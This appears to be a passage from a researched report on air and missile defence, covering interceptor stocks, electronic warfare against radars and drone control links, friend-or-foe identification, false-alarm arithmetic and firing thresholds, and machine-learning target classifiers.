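Ballistic missiles come in much smaller numbers but get through far more often. Russia fired 123 in July 2026, and Ukraine stopped 28 percent of them. On 6 July it stopped none, which Kyiv Dialogue took as a sign of a critical shortage of interceptors. Welsch adds that Russia has made the missiles harder to hit by steepening their final dive. In April the rate had fallen to 17 percent, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation suggested that American use of interceptors against Iran may have contributed by delaying new supplies.

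CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* puts the 2026 interception rate for ballistic missiles at 10.2 percent. Its count of 167 missiles since January is much smaller than the monitor's, which averages 78 a month, so the two evidently use different records. In both, most ballistic missiles get through. Shortages have also affected defence against cruise missiles. In January 2026, Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* found that Ukraine was stopping only about a third of all incoming missiles but a very high share of drones.

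The 2026 war with Iran used up more interceptors than American factories can quickly replace. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 of about 2,330 Patriot interceptors in 39 days, or roughly 27 to 37 a day. They also fired 190 to 290 of about 360 THAAD interceptors. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that by late July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS analysts put the remaining stocks at 759 to 827 Patriots and 234 to 278 THAADs. The later estimate assumed a prewar stock of 452 THAADs rather than about 360, so outsiders' figures for this weapon are uncertain by about a hundred.

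In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park describes interception rates as high though not perfect, with some attacks causing casualties and extensive damage to bases. Park also says that thinner stocks may force the United States and its partners to "take more risks with interceptions", and that ballistic missile defence has no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD. One such risk would be to fire one interceptor at each missile instead of two. If each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, 100 interceptors fired in pairs at 50 missiles would stop 48 on average and let two through. The same 100 interceptors fired singly at 100 missiles would stop 80 and let 20 through.

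A Standard Missile 3 costs $28.7 million and takes about five and a half years to deliver, according to Small Wars Journal, which estimates that the war used 130 to 250 of the 410 in stock. The shortage reportedly led President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). In November, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) still rated a few munitions critically short.

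### Finding the limit that matters

A rough formula separates these limits. If the defence fires one interceptor at each target:

*targets stopped = hit chance × the smallest of (targets detected, targets cleared for firing, interceptors available)*

Suppose the same 40 drones attack without decoys, the radar detects 36, and the defence has 30 interceptors within reach, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting. One operator clears 16 drones, so the defence stops about 13. Two operators clear 32, but with only 30 interceptors the defence stops about 24. Software that cleared all 36 at once would give the same result. With ten more interceptors, the defence would stop about 26 drones with two operators and about 29 with the software. To stop more, it would need a radar that detected the other four drones, or interceptors that hit more often.

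Faster approval can do harm when interceptors are scarce. Suppose the attack again includes the 40 decoys, the radar detects everything, and the defence is back to 30 interceptors. Software that cannot recognise a decoy fires all 30 immediately, hits about 12 armed drones and has no interceptors left. Two operators who can recognise a decoy after 15 seconds examine 32 tracks and fire at the 16 armed drones among them. They hit about 13 and keep 14 interceptors for the next wave.

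Cost also limits how many targets a defender can shoot down. Russia's Banderol, a small jet-powered cross between a drone and a cruise missile, costs about a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor, according to Welsch. A defender who fires two Patriots at each one spends 20 times what the attacker does, however quickly the crew approves the shots.

Cheap interceptor drones ease the shortages of money and ammunition, but operators' attention can again limit how many targets they can handle. If a pilot has to steer each interceptor by hand, each target takes several minutes instead of a 15-second decision. According to CSIS, a single attack by a small piloted drone at the front takes three to six people. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is meant to avoid this by finding and destroying incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval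 for every shot in a saturation attack can lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire. This could happen when interceptors are plentiful but targets have to queue for a few operators. However, the article gives no figures for how often Octopus picks the wrong target.

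## What electronic warfare does to sensors, tracks and control links

The calculations so far assume that a radar shows every target within its range and nothing else, which electronic warfare can prevent in two ways. Jamming masks the real signal with noise, which hides targets until they are close, while deception adds false targets or distorts real ones. An attacker can also use either method against the radio links between people and their weapons.

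### Jamming and burn-through range

Radar energy spreads out on its way to a target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each leg weakens the signal with the square of the distance, so the returning echo falls with the fourth power of range. Noise from a jammer on the target makes the trip only once and falls with the square. At long range the jammer therefore has a large advantage, which shrinks as it approaches. Each time the distance halves, the noise at the radar becomes four times stronger and the echo 16 times stronger. Dividing one by the other gives:

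*noise ÷ echo = 4π × range² × jammer power ÷ (radar power × target's reflecting area)*

Both powers include the focusing effect of the transmitting antenna. If *k* is the highest ratio of noise to echo at which the radar can still pick out the target, then:

*burn-through range = √(k × radar power × reflecting area ÷ (4π × jammer power))*

Burn-through range is the distance inside which a radar can detect a target despite the target's jamming. *Burn-Through / Crossover Range*, a chapter of the US Navy's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook*, gives the example of a 100-kilowatt radar and an aircraft with a 100-watt jammer and a reflecting area of 18 m². The jamming noise and the radar echo are equally strong at 2.4 km. If jamming works only while the noise is at least four times as strong as the echo, as the chapter assumes, burn-through occurs at about 5 km. A missile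 with a reflecting area of 0.1 m² could get the same protection from a jammer of little more than half a watt, because its echo is so much weaker.

Real radars do better than this simple formula predicts, partly because they add up many pulses, which strengthens the echoes relative to the noise. *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Navy's test pilots, also describes radars that change frequency from pulse to pulse. A jammer that cannot predict the next frequency has to spread its noise over all of them. If it covers ten times the radar's bandwidth, only a tenth of its power reaches the receiver, and the burn-through range roughly triples.

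The ship in the earlier example illustrates the effect of jamming on decision time. It detects a missile 27.6 km away, flying 5 m above the sea. Tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight take about 10 seconds regardless of jamming.

| Detection range | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6 km (no jamming) | 75 s | 20 s |
| 13.8 km | 29 s | 4 s |
| 10.7 km | 19 s | 0 s |
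| 5 km | 0 s | 7 s too late |

Halving the detection range leaves the ship's crew only a fifth of its decision time against the faster missile. In the earlier example, a Patriot battery had about 23 seconds to verify a Khalij Fars missile detected at 100 km. If jamming cut that range to 50 km, even an instant decision would come 25 seconds too late. Weak jamming may not reduce the ship's decision time at all, because the horizon still limits detection as long as burn-through happens beyond 27.6 km.

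The jammer can also fly separately and stay far away while the missile approaches. Its noise at the radar then stays constant, and burn-through range falls with the fourth root of its power, so quadrupling the power cuts the range by 29 percent instead of half. Such a jammer usually has to get in through the radar's sidelobes, the weak beams that every antenna has to the sides of its main one. To counter this, Masters describes adding a second antenna that receives equally from all directions. If a signal is stronger in the second antenna than in the main one, it came in from the side, and the radar discards it.

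Noise from a jammer on the target appears on an operator's screen as a bright streak along one bearing. The streak shows the jammer's direction but hides its distance, according to Radartutorial.eu's *Self Protection Jammer*. Two radars in different places can recover the distance by finding where their streaks cross, and some missiles can home in on the jammer. But several jammers can produce false crossing points. If two radars each see three streaks, there are up to nine crossing points, only three of which mark real jammers.

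### False echoes, decoys and false positions

Deceptive jamming takes much less power than noise jamming because the jammer only has to imitate an echo. But the imitation has to match the radar's frequency, pulse length and timing, which is difficult. Modern jammers do this by recording the radar's pulse in a digital radio-frequency memory and sending back an altered copy. Microwaves & RF's *DRFMs Serve as Waveform Recorders* explains that changing the copy's delay, phase and amplitude alters the target's apparent location, speed and size.

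A jammer can create a false target by copying a radar's pulse and sending it back late. The radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, at 150 m per microsecond, so a copy sent 20 microseconds late appears 3 km behind the jammer. To create a false target in front of itself, the jammer has to send the copy before the next pulse arrives, so it must predict when that will be. A radar can prevent this by varying the interval between pulses at random.

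A jammer can also reply when the radar's main beam points elsewhere, sending its signal in through a sidelobe. The radar treats every signal it receives as coming from the direction of the main beam, so it displays a false target there. If the jammer keeps its copies equally strong, the false targets form a ring around the radar, all at the same distance.

Range-gate pull-off attacks a track the radar already holds. To follow a target, the radar accepts echoes only during a short time window, called the range gate, around the expected arrival of the next echo. The jammer first sends a stronger copy of the echo, timed to coincide with the real one. It then delays each copy slightly more than the last, and the gate follows the stronger signal. Suppose a missile is 25 km away and closing at 850 m/s, and its jammer adds 2 microseconds of delay every second. After ten seconds the missile is at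 16.5 km, but the radar reports it at 19.5 km and closing at 550 m/s. When the jammer then switches off, the gate contains no echo. If the radar needs five seconds to find the missile again, the missile flies another 4 km.

A radar can detect this trick by also measuring speed from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the target moves. The Doppler reading would still be 850 m/s. A more capable jammer also shifts the frequency of its copies so that the two readings agree.

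Decoys return a real radar echo. The oldest kind is chaff, a cloud of thin conducting strips cut to half the radar's wavelength. Chaff slows to the speed of the wind almost at once, so a Doppler radar can usually distinguish it from an aircraft. This test fails above the atmosphere, where a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. They separate only when the air begins to slow the balloon, and by then the defender may have only seconds left.

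False satellite-navigation signals can make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The real signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with a convincing imitation. Defenders use this to send drones off course, but an attacker can also use it against a mobile radar that gets its position from satellites. If the radar's calculated position is 2 km too far east, every track it reports will be too. Nothing on its own screen looks wrong, but a network that combines its data with another radar's may show two tracks for every aircraft.

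### False tracks from friendly radars

Some false tracks need no enemy. When two radars of the same type stand close together and use the same frequency, each can receive the other's pulses and treat them as echoes. Usually these appear as scattered dots. But if both radars send pulses at nearly the same interval, each stray pulse arrives slightly earlier or later than the last, and the dots line up into something that moves. Its apparent speed is:

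*false speed = ½ × speed of light × fractional difference between the pulse intervals*

The two radars' clocks could easily differ by six parts in a million, and a smaller difference than that produces a false target moving at 850 m/s. Giving the radars separate frequencies or varying their pulse intervals breaks up the pattern, but crews who set up near each other in a hurry have to coordinate this first. Friendly transmissions can also block identification. In US Army tests before 2003, aircraft failed to identify themselves because too many requests had overloaded their transponders, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

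| Cause | What the operator may see | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from the target | A bright streak along one bearing | A second radar at another angle |
| Replayed pulses | Extra targets, sometimes in a ring | A second radar that places them elsewhere |
| Range-gate pull-off | A track that slows, then disappears | Doppler speed that disagrees with the change in range |
| Chaff | A bright patch drifting with the wind | Its low Doppler speed |
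| Decoy drone | An ordinary track | A camera, if it can see enough detail |
| False position of one's own radar | Normal tracks, doubled on the network | A surveyed position or an inertial system |
| A friendly radar | Scattered dots or a steady false track | A change of frequency or pulse interval |

### When the link to the operator breaks

Jammers have less of an advantage against a radio link than against a radar, because the operator's signal, like the jammer's, travels only one way, while a radar's must go out and back. Masters concludes that the jammer must be closer to the receiver than the operator is, or more powerful. An interceptor drone brings its receiver closer to the jammer when it flies towards an incoming drone that carries one. Suppose the operator is 10 km from the interceptor and steers it with a 10-watt transmitter. When the two drones are 100 m apart, the jammer is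 a hundred times closer than the operator, and one milliwatt in the right band is enough to match the operator's signal. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last stretch, when steering matters most.

CSIS calls the control link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, most of which fall or drift off course without it. Both sides in Ukraine have responded by having software on the drone steer the last part of the flight. The operator flies towards the target and marks it on the video, and the software then keeps the target in the centre of the image and steers towards it without needing a radio signal. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew Ukraine's drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final approach.

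Interceptors have also become more autonomous. Ukraine's Zirka interceptor brought down a Russian jet-powered drone using vision software that detects the target, tracks it and guides the interceptor into it, leaving the crew mostly to manage the closing speed (Zoria (2026), in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*). Russia's V2U is the closest to a fully autonomous drone, but CSIS judges that no country has yet fielded one that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it without help.

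With onboard guidance, a person may still choose the target, but nobody can call the interceptor back after the control link fails. If the link fails when the interceptor is 500 m from the target and closing at 100 m/s, the operator has no control for the last five seconds. That matters little if the software stays on the right object, but if it switches to a friendly drone crossing its field of view, nobody can correct the mistake.

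Software unaffected by radio noise can still be deceived by what its camera shows. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an October interview about AI guidance, discusses dummy targets as a countermeasure because jamming may no longer work. Crews that steer by satellite internet are also vulnerable to outages. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that Ukraine was stopping more jet-powered drones but that Starlink outages threatened this progress.

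Jamming can isolate a whole battery as well as a single drone. After Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, an Army briefing listed jammed communications among the problems and warned that some units lacked continuous access to the shared air picture. It urged "every effort" to avoid "autonomous fire units". In Army usage, an autonomous unit is one that has lost contact with its headquarters, though Government Executive connects this recommendation with the briefing's advice to run the system manually. Either reading raises the concern that a battery fighting alone has only its own radar to rely on, and if someone is jamming its radio, they may be jamming the radar too.

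### Electronic warfare at machine speed

Machines have long handled much of electronic warfare, because a radar may send thousands of pulses a second and no operator can choose a reply to each. Masters wrote in 1981 that equipment for identifying immediate threats was already mostly automatic. Such equipment measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse interval, then looks for a match in a threat library, a file of known radars. In an automatic system, the matching entry also determines the countermeasure, such as a burst of noise, a pull-off sequence or a release of chaff.

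A library's weakness is that people have to write it. The most detailed public test is of EPAWSS, which warns F-15 fighter crews about hostile radars and can jam those radars. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found in *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* that the software for building the library was hard to use and too slow to meet the Air Force's requirements. It rated the system as effective in the tested conditions, but its performance in modern combat as unknown. It called the jamming "potentially effective". The jamming results differed between ground and flight tests, and the Air Force had not flown comparison missions without EPAWSS, so the flights could not show how much the jamming helped.

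A library also fails when a radar can change its behaviour through software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme to deal with such radars. The system picks out the unknown signal from the others, works out what threat the radar poses, creates a countermeasure, and checks from the radar's reaction whether it worked. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, described this to AFCEA, a military electronics association, as "cognitive electronic warfare".

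The last of the four steps is the hardest to trust, because the enemy controls the evidence. A radar crew can make a poor countermeasure look successful by switching the radar to search mode, as if it had lost the target, while another sensor keeps tracking it. A system that learns from this will repeat the failed countermeasure.

Few results have been published. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) reported success against advanced threats in laboratory tests in which the simulated threats reacted to the jamming. According to FlightGlobal, the company has since described plans to add such functions to EPAWSS in stages. In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) and the software company Shield AI announced a flight test in which drones detected and analysed unknown emitters, shared the data and rerouted the drones behind them through a safer area without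 human input. The test shows that the parts can work together, but it gives little evidence of how often they would, because the companies gave no detection rates, error rates or number of flights.

DOT&E reported that no American range had enough transmitters, or enough kinds of them, to reproduce an equally capable opponent's jamming of radar, satellite navigation and data links, which limits what testers can learn about its effects. In the 2025 financial year, a Pentagon team reviewed 38 projects on AI in electronic warfare to work out how to test such systems and what to measure, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*.

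Radars are becoming adaptive too. 吴 (2026), in *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, contrasts older radars, whose resistance to jamming depends on preset parameters, with ones that learn during combat. 吴 writes that "cognitive radar" is moving from concept to reality, but gives no test results. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) treats the choice of frequency as a repeated game in which the radar learns a strategy against a jammer it has no prior knowledge of. This can help against a predictable jammer. If the jammer always attacked the frequency of the previous pulse, a radar picking at random from ten frequencies would lose one pulse in ten on average. A radar that had learned this pattern would lose none, because it would never use the same frequency twice in a row.

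Machine learning can also help before an attack. Cai, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to decide where to place radars under jamming, in *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*. Its layouts gave similar coverage to those from an evolutionary search, which improves candidate layouts over many rounds, but it produced them about 7,000 times faster. A commander could use that speed to replan a defence after losing a radar, though the trucks carrying the remaining radars would still need time to move.

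These networks also give attackers a new target for deception. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) develops an attack that alters signals so that a cognitive radar's neural network misreads them. The experiment used simulated jamming signals because real engagement data is classified. Most public research on both attack and defence has the same limitation, so good results may not carry over to combat.

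### People, software and a second sensor

The effects of electronic warfare seem to support two opposite conclusions about human control. One is that a corrupted sensor picture calls for human judgement, because people notice when something makes no sense. Masters supports this conclusion, writing that an automatic tracker is more accurate than a person in clear conditions, but that under jamming a person "often can outperform an automatic system". He also considers an experienced operator indispensable for recognising new tricks.

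But Masters was writing about operators who worked much closer to the raw signal, some of whom could recognise jamming by its sound. On a modern console, software has usually judged the echoes already, and the operator sees a symbol with a speed and a label. If the software has accepted a false echo, the screen no longer shows the detail that might have exposed it. Masters also notes that attackers usually use range-gate pull-off to make the automatic tracker lose its target and force the crew to track by hand, which is normally less accurate.

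A person who reads the same corrupted data as the machine can still do better, unless the false signal is a perfect copy and the person knows nothing else. Operators often know something else, for example that a friendly aircraft is due to return on that route, or that the neighbouring battery has just switched on its radar. Their advantage comes from that extra information, and it disappears if nobody passes the information on or there is no time to use it. None of the tests described above compared a crew with software on the same jammed picture, so there is no modern figure to set beside Masters' judgement.

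Noise jamming is obvious, so a system can be set to alert the operator when it appears. Successful deception produces a clean track and raises no alarm, so a rule that refers only uncertain cases to the operator will miss those in which the software is wrong but reports high confidence.

An independent sensor can settle many of these disputes, whoever reads it. Suppose that half the tracks of a certain kind have turned out to be false echoes. Checking the original radar again leaves the chance that such a track is real at 50 percent. Now suppose an infrared camera detects 90 percent of real missiles and reports one in an empty sky 5 percent of the time. If the camera confirms the track, the chance that it is real rises to about 95 percent, and if the camera finds nothing, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

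A second sensor is a good check on the first only if the two fail for different reasons. The same replayed pulse may deceive two radars of the same type placed side by side. A radar at another angle is much better, because a false echo 3 km behind the jammer appears in a different place for each radar. Networks can also create false agreement by passing one radar's track along two routes, so that a single measurement looks like two. For a ballistic missile, a satellite that detected the heat of the launch provides evidence that a jammer near the battery cannot affect. A low-flying drone gives no such warning, and cloud can hide it from a camera.

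Even good confirmation shows only that something is there, not whose it is. It can also come too late. With its detection range halved, the ship in the example has about four seconds to decide whether to fire at the 850 m/s missile, less than an operator has if finding and judging the camera image takes five. Software can compare the two sensors in time, but someone has to decide before the attack whether the software should fire when the sensors disagree.

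## Deciding whether a track is hostile

Once a crew knows that a track is a real object, they still have to decide whose it is. They usually have no clear proof that it is an enemy, only a few clues, most of which would also fit some friendly aircraft. They must judge from these clues how likely the track is to be hostile, and whether that is likely enough to justify firing.

### The clues and how they mislead

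The quickest clue is IFF (identification friend or foe). A battery or ship sends an encrypted radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns an encrypted reply. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that encryption stops an enemy from posing as a friend or sending false queries that trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves. An enemy could still record a genuine query and replay it, so forces have to change the codes often. Some American air defence units in Europe complained that handling the codes was so much work that it stifled their training.

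A valid IFF reply is strong evidence of a friend, but a missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off, loaded with an old code or, as in the Army's tests before 2003, overloaded with queries. An ally may have incompatible equipment. Airliners carry civil transponders, which do not answer the encrypted military query.

The American military knew that its older system, Mode 4, was unreliable. In November 2001 a Pentagon council told the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures. The resulting manual, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), appeared about three months before the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 still "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody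 had fixed it.

According to Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020), the replacement, Mode 5, has stronger encryption and a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge before firing that an aircraft answers even under radio silence. In 2014 DOT&E reported that neither Patriot nor Aegis could yet make full use of lethal interrogation. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, a military data link. A later Patriot upgrade included Mode 5, but DOT&E classified its report on the tests.

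Speed and height are most useful for identifying ballistic missiles. Even so, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 after the system classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. An aircraft's radar and radio emissions can reveal its type, unless the pilot keeps the equipment switched off. But the type may not show which side the aircraft is on. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France fought on opposite sides but flew the same type of French-made aircraft. Crews also tend to assume that every aircraft in a hostile formation is hostile, though one may be a friendly fighter chasing the others.

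Commanders can set corridors of fixed route and height for returning aircraft. The Army briefing described by Government Executive recommended such "procedural methods" because electronic identification had shown "low reliability". However, a damaged aircraft may not be able to reach its corridor, and an enemy who learns the route can use it. A neighbouring unit may know more about a track, but this helps only if the two units can share data and agree that they are looking at the same object. The Defense Science Board found that the links and software for this were "simply not there" in 2003, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

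A pilot or a camera can sometimes check a target visually, but many missiles reach much farther than anyone can see. Getting closer doesn't always help. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in air defence training, crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, because the aircraft were very close before they could engage. Crews who had just come under attack were also more likely to call the next aircraft hostile.

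Small drones are even harder to identify because many carry no IFF. *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting stickers on each friendly drone's rotor blades to give it a recognisable radar echo. An enemy who captured such a drone might copy its stickers.

### Why most alarms can be false

How strongly a clue suggests that a track is hostile depends on the ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft in the area. Suppose 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF and hostile aircraft never answer. If there are 100 friendly aircraft for each hostile one, five friendly aircraft will be silent for each hostile one, so a silent track has a one-in-six chance of being hostile. If there are 4,000, the chance is about one in 200.

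The same reasoning applies to any method that labels tracks hostile. Let *R* be the number of friendly tracks for each hostile one, *d* the share of hostile tracks the method flags, and *f* the share of friendly tracks it flags by mistake. For each hostile track, the method produces *d* correct alarms and *R × f* false ones on average, so Bayes' rule gives:

*chance that an alarm is real = d ÷ (d + R × f)*

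In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board put at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even if a method detected 99 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of friendly ones, only about one alarm in five would be a real threat. For 99 percent of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 2.5 in a million, 400 times lower. To be 95 percent confident that a system achieved that rate, testers would need about 1.2 million independent friendly tracks without a false alarm.

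Sorties are only a rough stand-in for tracks. Several batteries may detect the same aircraft, and the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions. If each of the 60 batteries had detected every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings, and even a rate of 2.5 false alarms per million would have produced about six over the war. But few aircraft resemble a falling missile, so the ratio among steep, fast tracks was much lower than 4,000 to 1. The ratio also changes from minute to minute. After a satellite detects a launch, a track that appears where and when the missile should arrive is far more likely to be hostile than the same track an hour earlier.

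In a massed attack on a city with closed airspace, there may be nine attackers for every friendly aircraft. The table applies the same method, with its 99 percent detection rate and 0.1 percent false alarm rate, to different mixes of attackers and friendly aircraft.

| Friendly to hostile tracks | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance that an unflagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 1 | 20% | 0.00025% |
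| 100 to 1 | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 to 9 | 99.99% | 8% |

When most tracks are hostile, nearly every alarm is real, and the greater danger is failing to flag an attacker. Patriot's makers and trainers had prepared for these conditions. The board wrote that the system ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly matched to Iraq, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

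Crews can combine weak clues, but only if the clues are independent. Suppose silence on IFF is 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, and flying outside the corridors is ten times as likely. If independent, the two clues would together multiply the odds that the track is hostile by 200, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 20. But damage can both knock out a friendly aircraft's transponder and force it off its route. If half of all silent friends are also outside the corridors, the second clue only doubles the odds, bringing them to 1 in 100.

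### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the chance that a track is hostile is *p*. If the crew fire, they risk hitting a friend, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the cost of that mistake. If they hold fire, the expected cost is *p* × *L*, where *L* is the loss that destroying a real threat would prevent. Firing is better when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is above the threshold:

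*p\* = F ÷ (F + L)*

If a wrong shot and a failure to fire at a real threat are equally harmful, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent chance that the track is hostile. Counting only lives, if a wrong shot could kill 200 people in an airliner and a correct one would save 20 people on the ground, the threshold is 91 percent. If a wrong shot would kill two pilots and a correct one would save 50 people, it falls to about 4 percent. An alarm that is real one time in five justifies firing only if the harm from not firing at a real threat (*L*) is more than four times the harm from a wrong shot (*F*).

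*L* depends on what else could stop the attacker. The Office of Technology Assessment compares defending an aircraft carrier with defending a wide area in several layers. A single attacker that reaches a carrier can do enormous damage, so in wartime the Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or harmless. Over a wide area, a later layer may still stop an attacker that the first lets pass. *L* is therefore smaller for the first layer, so its crews need positive evidence of an enemy before they fire. The weapons control order "free" sets a low threshold for firing, and "tight" sets a high one.

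When interceptors are scarce, the cost *c* of using one also matters, and the threshold rises to (*F* + *c*) ÷ (*F* + *L*). *F* is the hardest figure to agree on. It includes more than the loss of the people aboard, because friendly fire also damages morale and can make crews too cautious in later fights. The Office also warns that very strict rules against friendly fire can raise total losses if enemy attacks that get through kill more people than the rules save.

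The formula assumes that the person deciding weighs both harms calmly. A crew whose own position is the target may require much less evidence than a distant commander.

### When waiting is worth it

A crew can often wait for a clearer camera image or a second IFF query. Waiting spares some friends, but it also lets some threats through, because the new evidence may be wrong and the chance of interception falls. Waiting is better than firing at once when:

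*(1 − p) × F × share of friends cleared > p × L × (1 − share of threats recognised × share of interception chance left)*

The left side is the loss avoided by not firing on friendly forces, and the right side is the extra loss from threats that the crew miss or can no longer stop.

The chance of interception often falls in steps as the crew waits to fire. In the earlier example of a ship facing a 300 m/s missile, the crew could wait 62 seconds and still have time for two shots, or 75 seconds and have time for one. If each shot has an 80 percent chance of hitting, the chance of stopping the missile stays at 96 percent for the first 62 seconds, then drops to 80 percent, and falls to zero after 75 seconds.

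Suppose the crew would lose their second shot if they made a camera check, and the camera recognises 90 percent of threats but mistakes 5 percent of friends for threats. The best choice depends on how sure the crew already are and how harmful a mistake would be.

| Cost of hitting a friend | Hold fire whatever the camera shows | Wait for the camera | Fire at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *L* | below 6% | 6–79% | above 79% |
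| Ten times *L* | below 40% | 40–97% | above 97% |

A check is useful only if it can change the decision. A second query may get a reply from a transponder that was briefly overloaded, but it adds nothing if the transponder has failed.

Research on other targets suggests how much a few extra seconds can help. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines. The system could identify a bird's species with more than 99 percent accuracy by following it for three to four seconds as its posture changed. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) reports tests of software that identifies ships from radar profiles, which record how strongly a target reflects at each point along its length. Two ships can look alike from some angles. On a dataset of 93 ships, the software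 identified the right one 74 percent of the time from a single profile and up to 91 percent from a series of profiles with the viewing angle added.

But the series combined profiles from separate moments, covering more varied angles than a radar would normally record in a few seconds. A missile flying straight at the radar hardly changes its angle, so extra looks would probably help less.

### What machine-learning classifiers can recognise

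Classifiers trained on radar echoes can identify targets well even under jamming if their training data included both the target types and the kinds of jamming. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed radar profiles of 12 simulated aircraft types with noise and up to four kinds of jamming. Their network identified the right type 94 percent of the time, and 76 percent at the worst noise and jamming tested. On measured profiles of three aircraft types, it reached 96 percent. The same four kinds of jamming appeared in training and testing, so the results do not show how well the network would work against a new kind.

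An ordinary classifier has to assign even an unfamiliar target to one of the types it knows. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, write that such classifiers "fail silently". They simulated the echoes of spinning rotor blades, and their best network recognised four familiar classes, including birds, 91 percent of the time. It scored only 56 percent at separating these classes from two drone types it had never seen, on a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. In a test with one unseen type it scored 25 percent, meaning it usually rated the new drone as more familiar than the classes it had trained on.

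The network was much better at sorting unfamiliar drones into separate groups, which the two researchers consider the more important result. But a defender first has to notice that a drone is unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues did better at this, scoring 91 percent with three unseen aircraft types, again in simulation.

Infrared detectors have trouble even finding drones. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested seven versions of a widely used detector on real footage. Every version missed more than 40 percent of the drones, and the one that missed the fewest also raised the most false alarms, which made up 37 percent of its detections. One version missed 22 percent of drones in scenes classed as sky but 68 percent in urban scenes. It missed 38 percent when the drone's temperature stood out from the background and 65 percent when the two were similar.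 It also mistook aircraft for drones.

The same version missed 99.9 percent of drones in another dataset, whose footage was filmed from the air and coloured differently. Detectors that use ordinary cameras have a similar weakness. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone methods, lists one that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one dataset and 0.50 on another. The infrared figures are for single frames, and a system that follows a drone across many frames should miss fewer drones. Tracking helps less if the drone stays in front of a background of the same temperature.

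Software can be designed to answer "unknown". *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a classifier of drone radio signals that represents each known type as a cloud of points. It measures how far a new signal is from the centre of each cloud, allowing for the cloud's spread. If the distance to the nearest type is more than three standard deviations above that type's average distance, the classifier answers "unknown".

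This option can make a classifier worse at recognising known signals. In a test by Shebert and colleagues, described in the survey *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025), a classifier without it recognised 94.5 percent of known radio signals but could not detect unknown ones. A classifier with it detected 95.5 percent of unknown signals but recognised only 86 percent of known ones. A signal labelled "unknown" may also be friendly. If distances follow a normal distribution, the three-deviation rule rejects about one familiar signal in 740. With 4,000 friendly tracks for each enemy track, the rule alone would label more than five friendly tracks "unknown" for each enemy track.

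A distance test offers little protection against a decoy that closely copies a friendly type, because its signal falls inside the friendly cloud.

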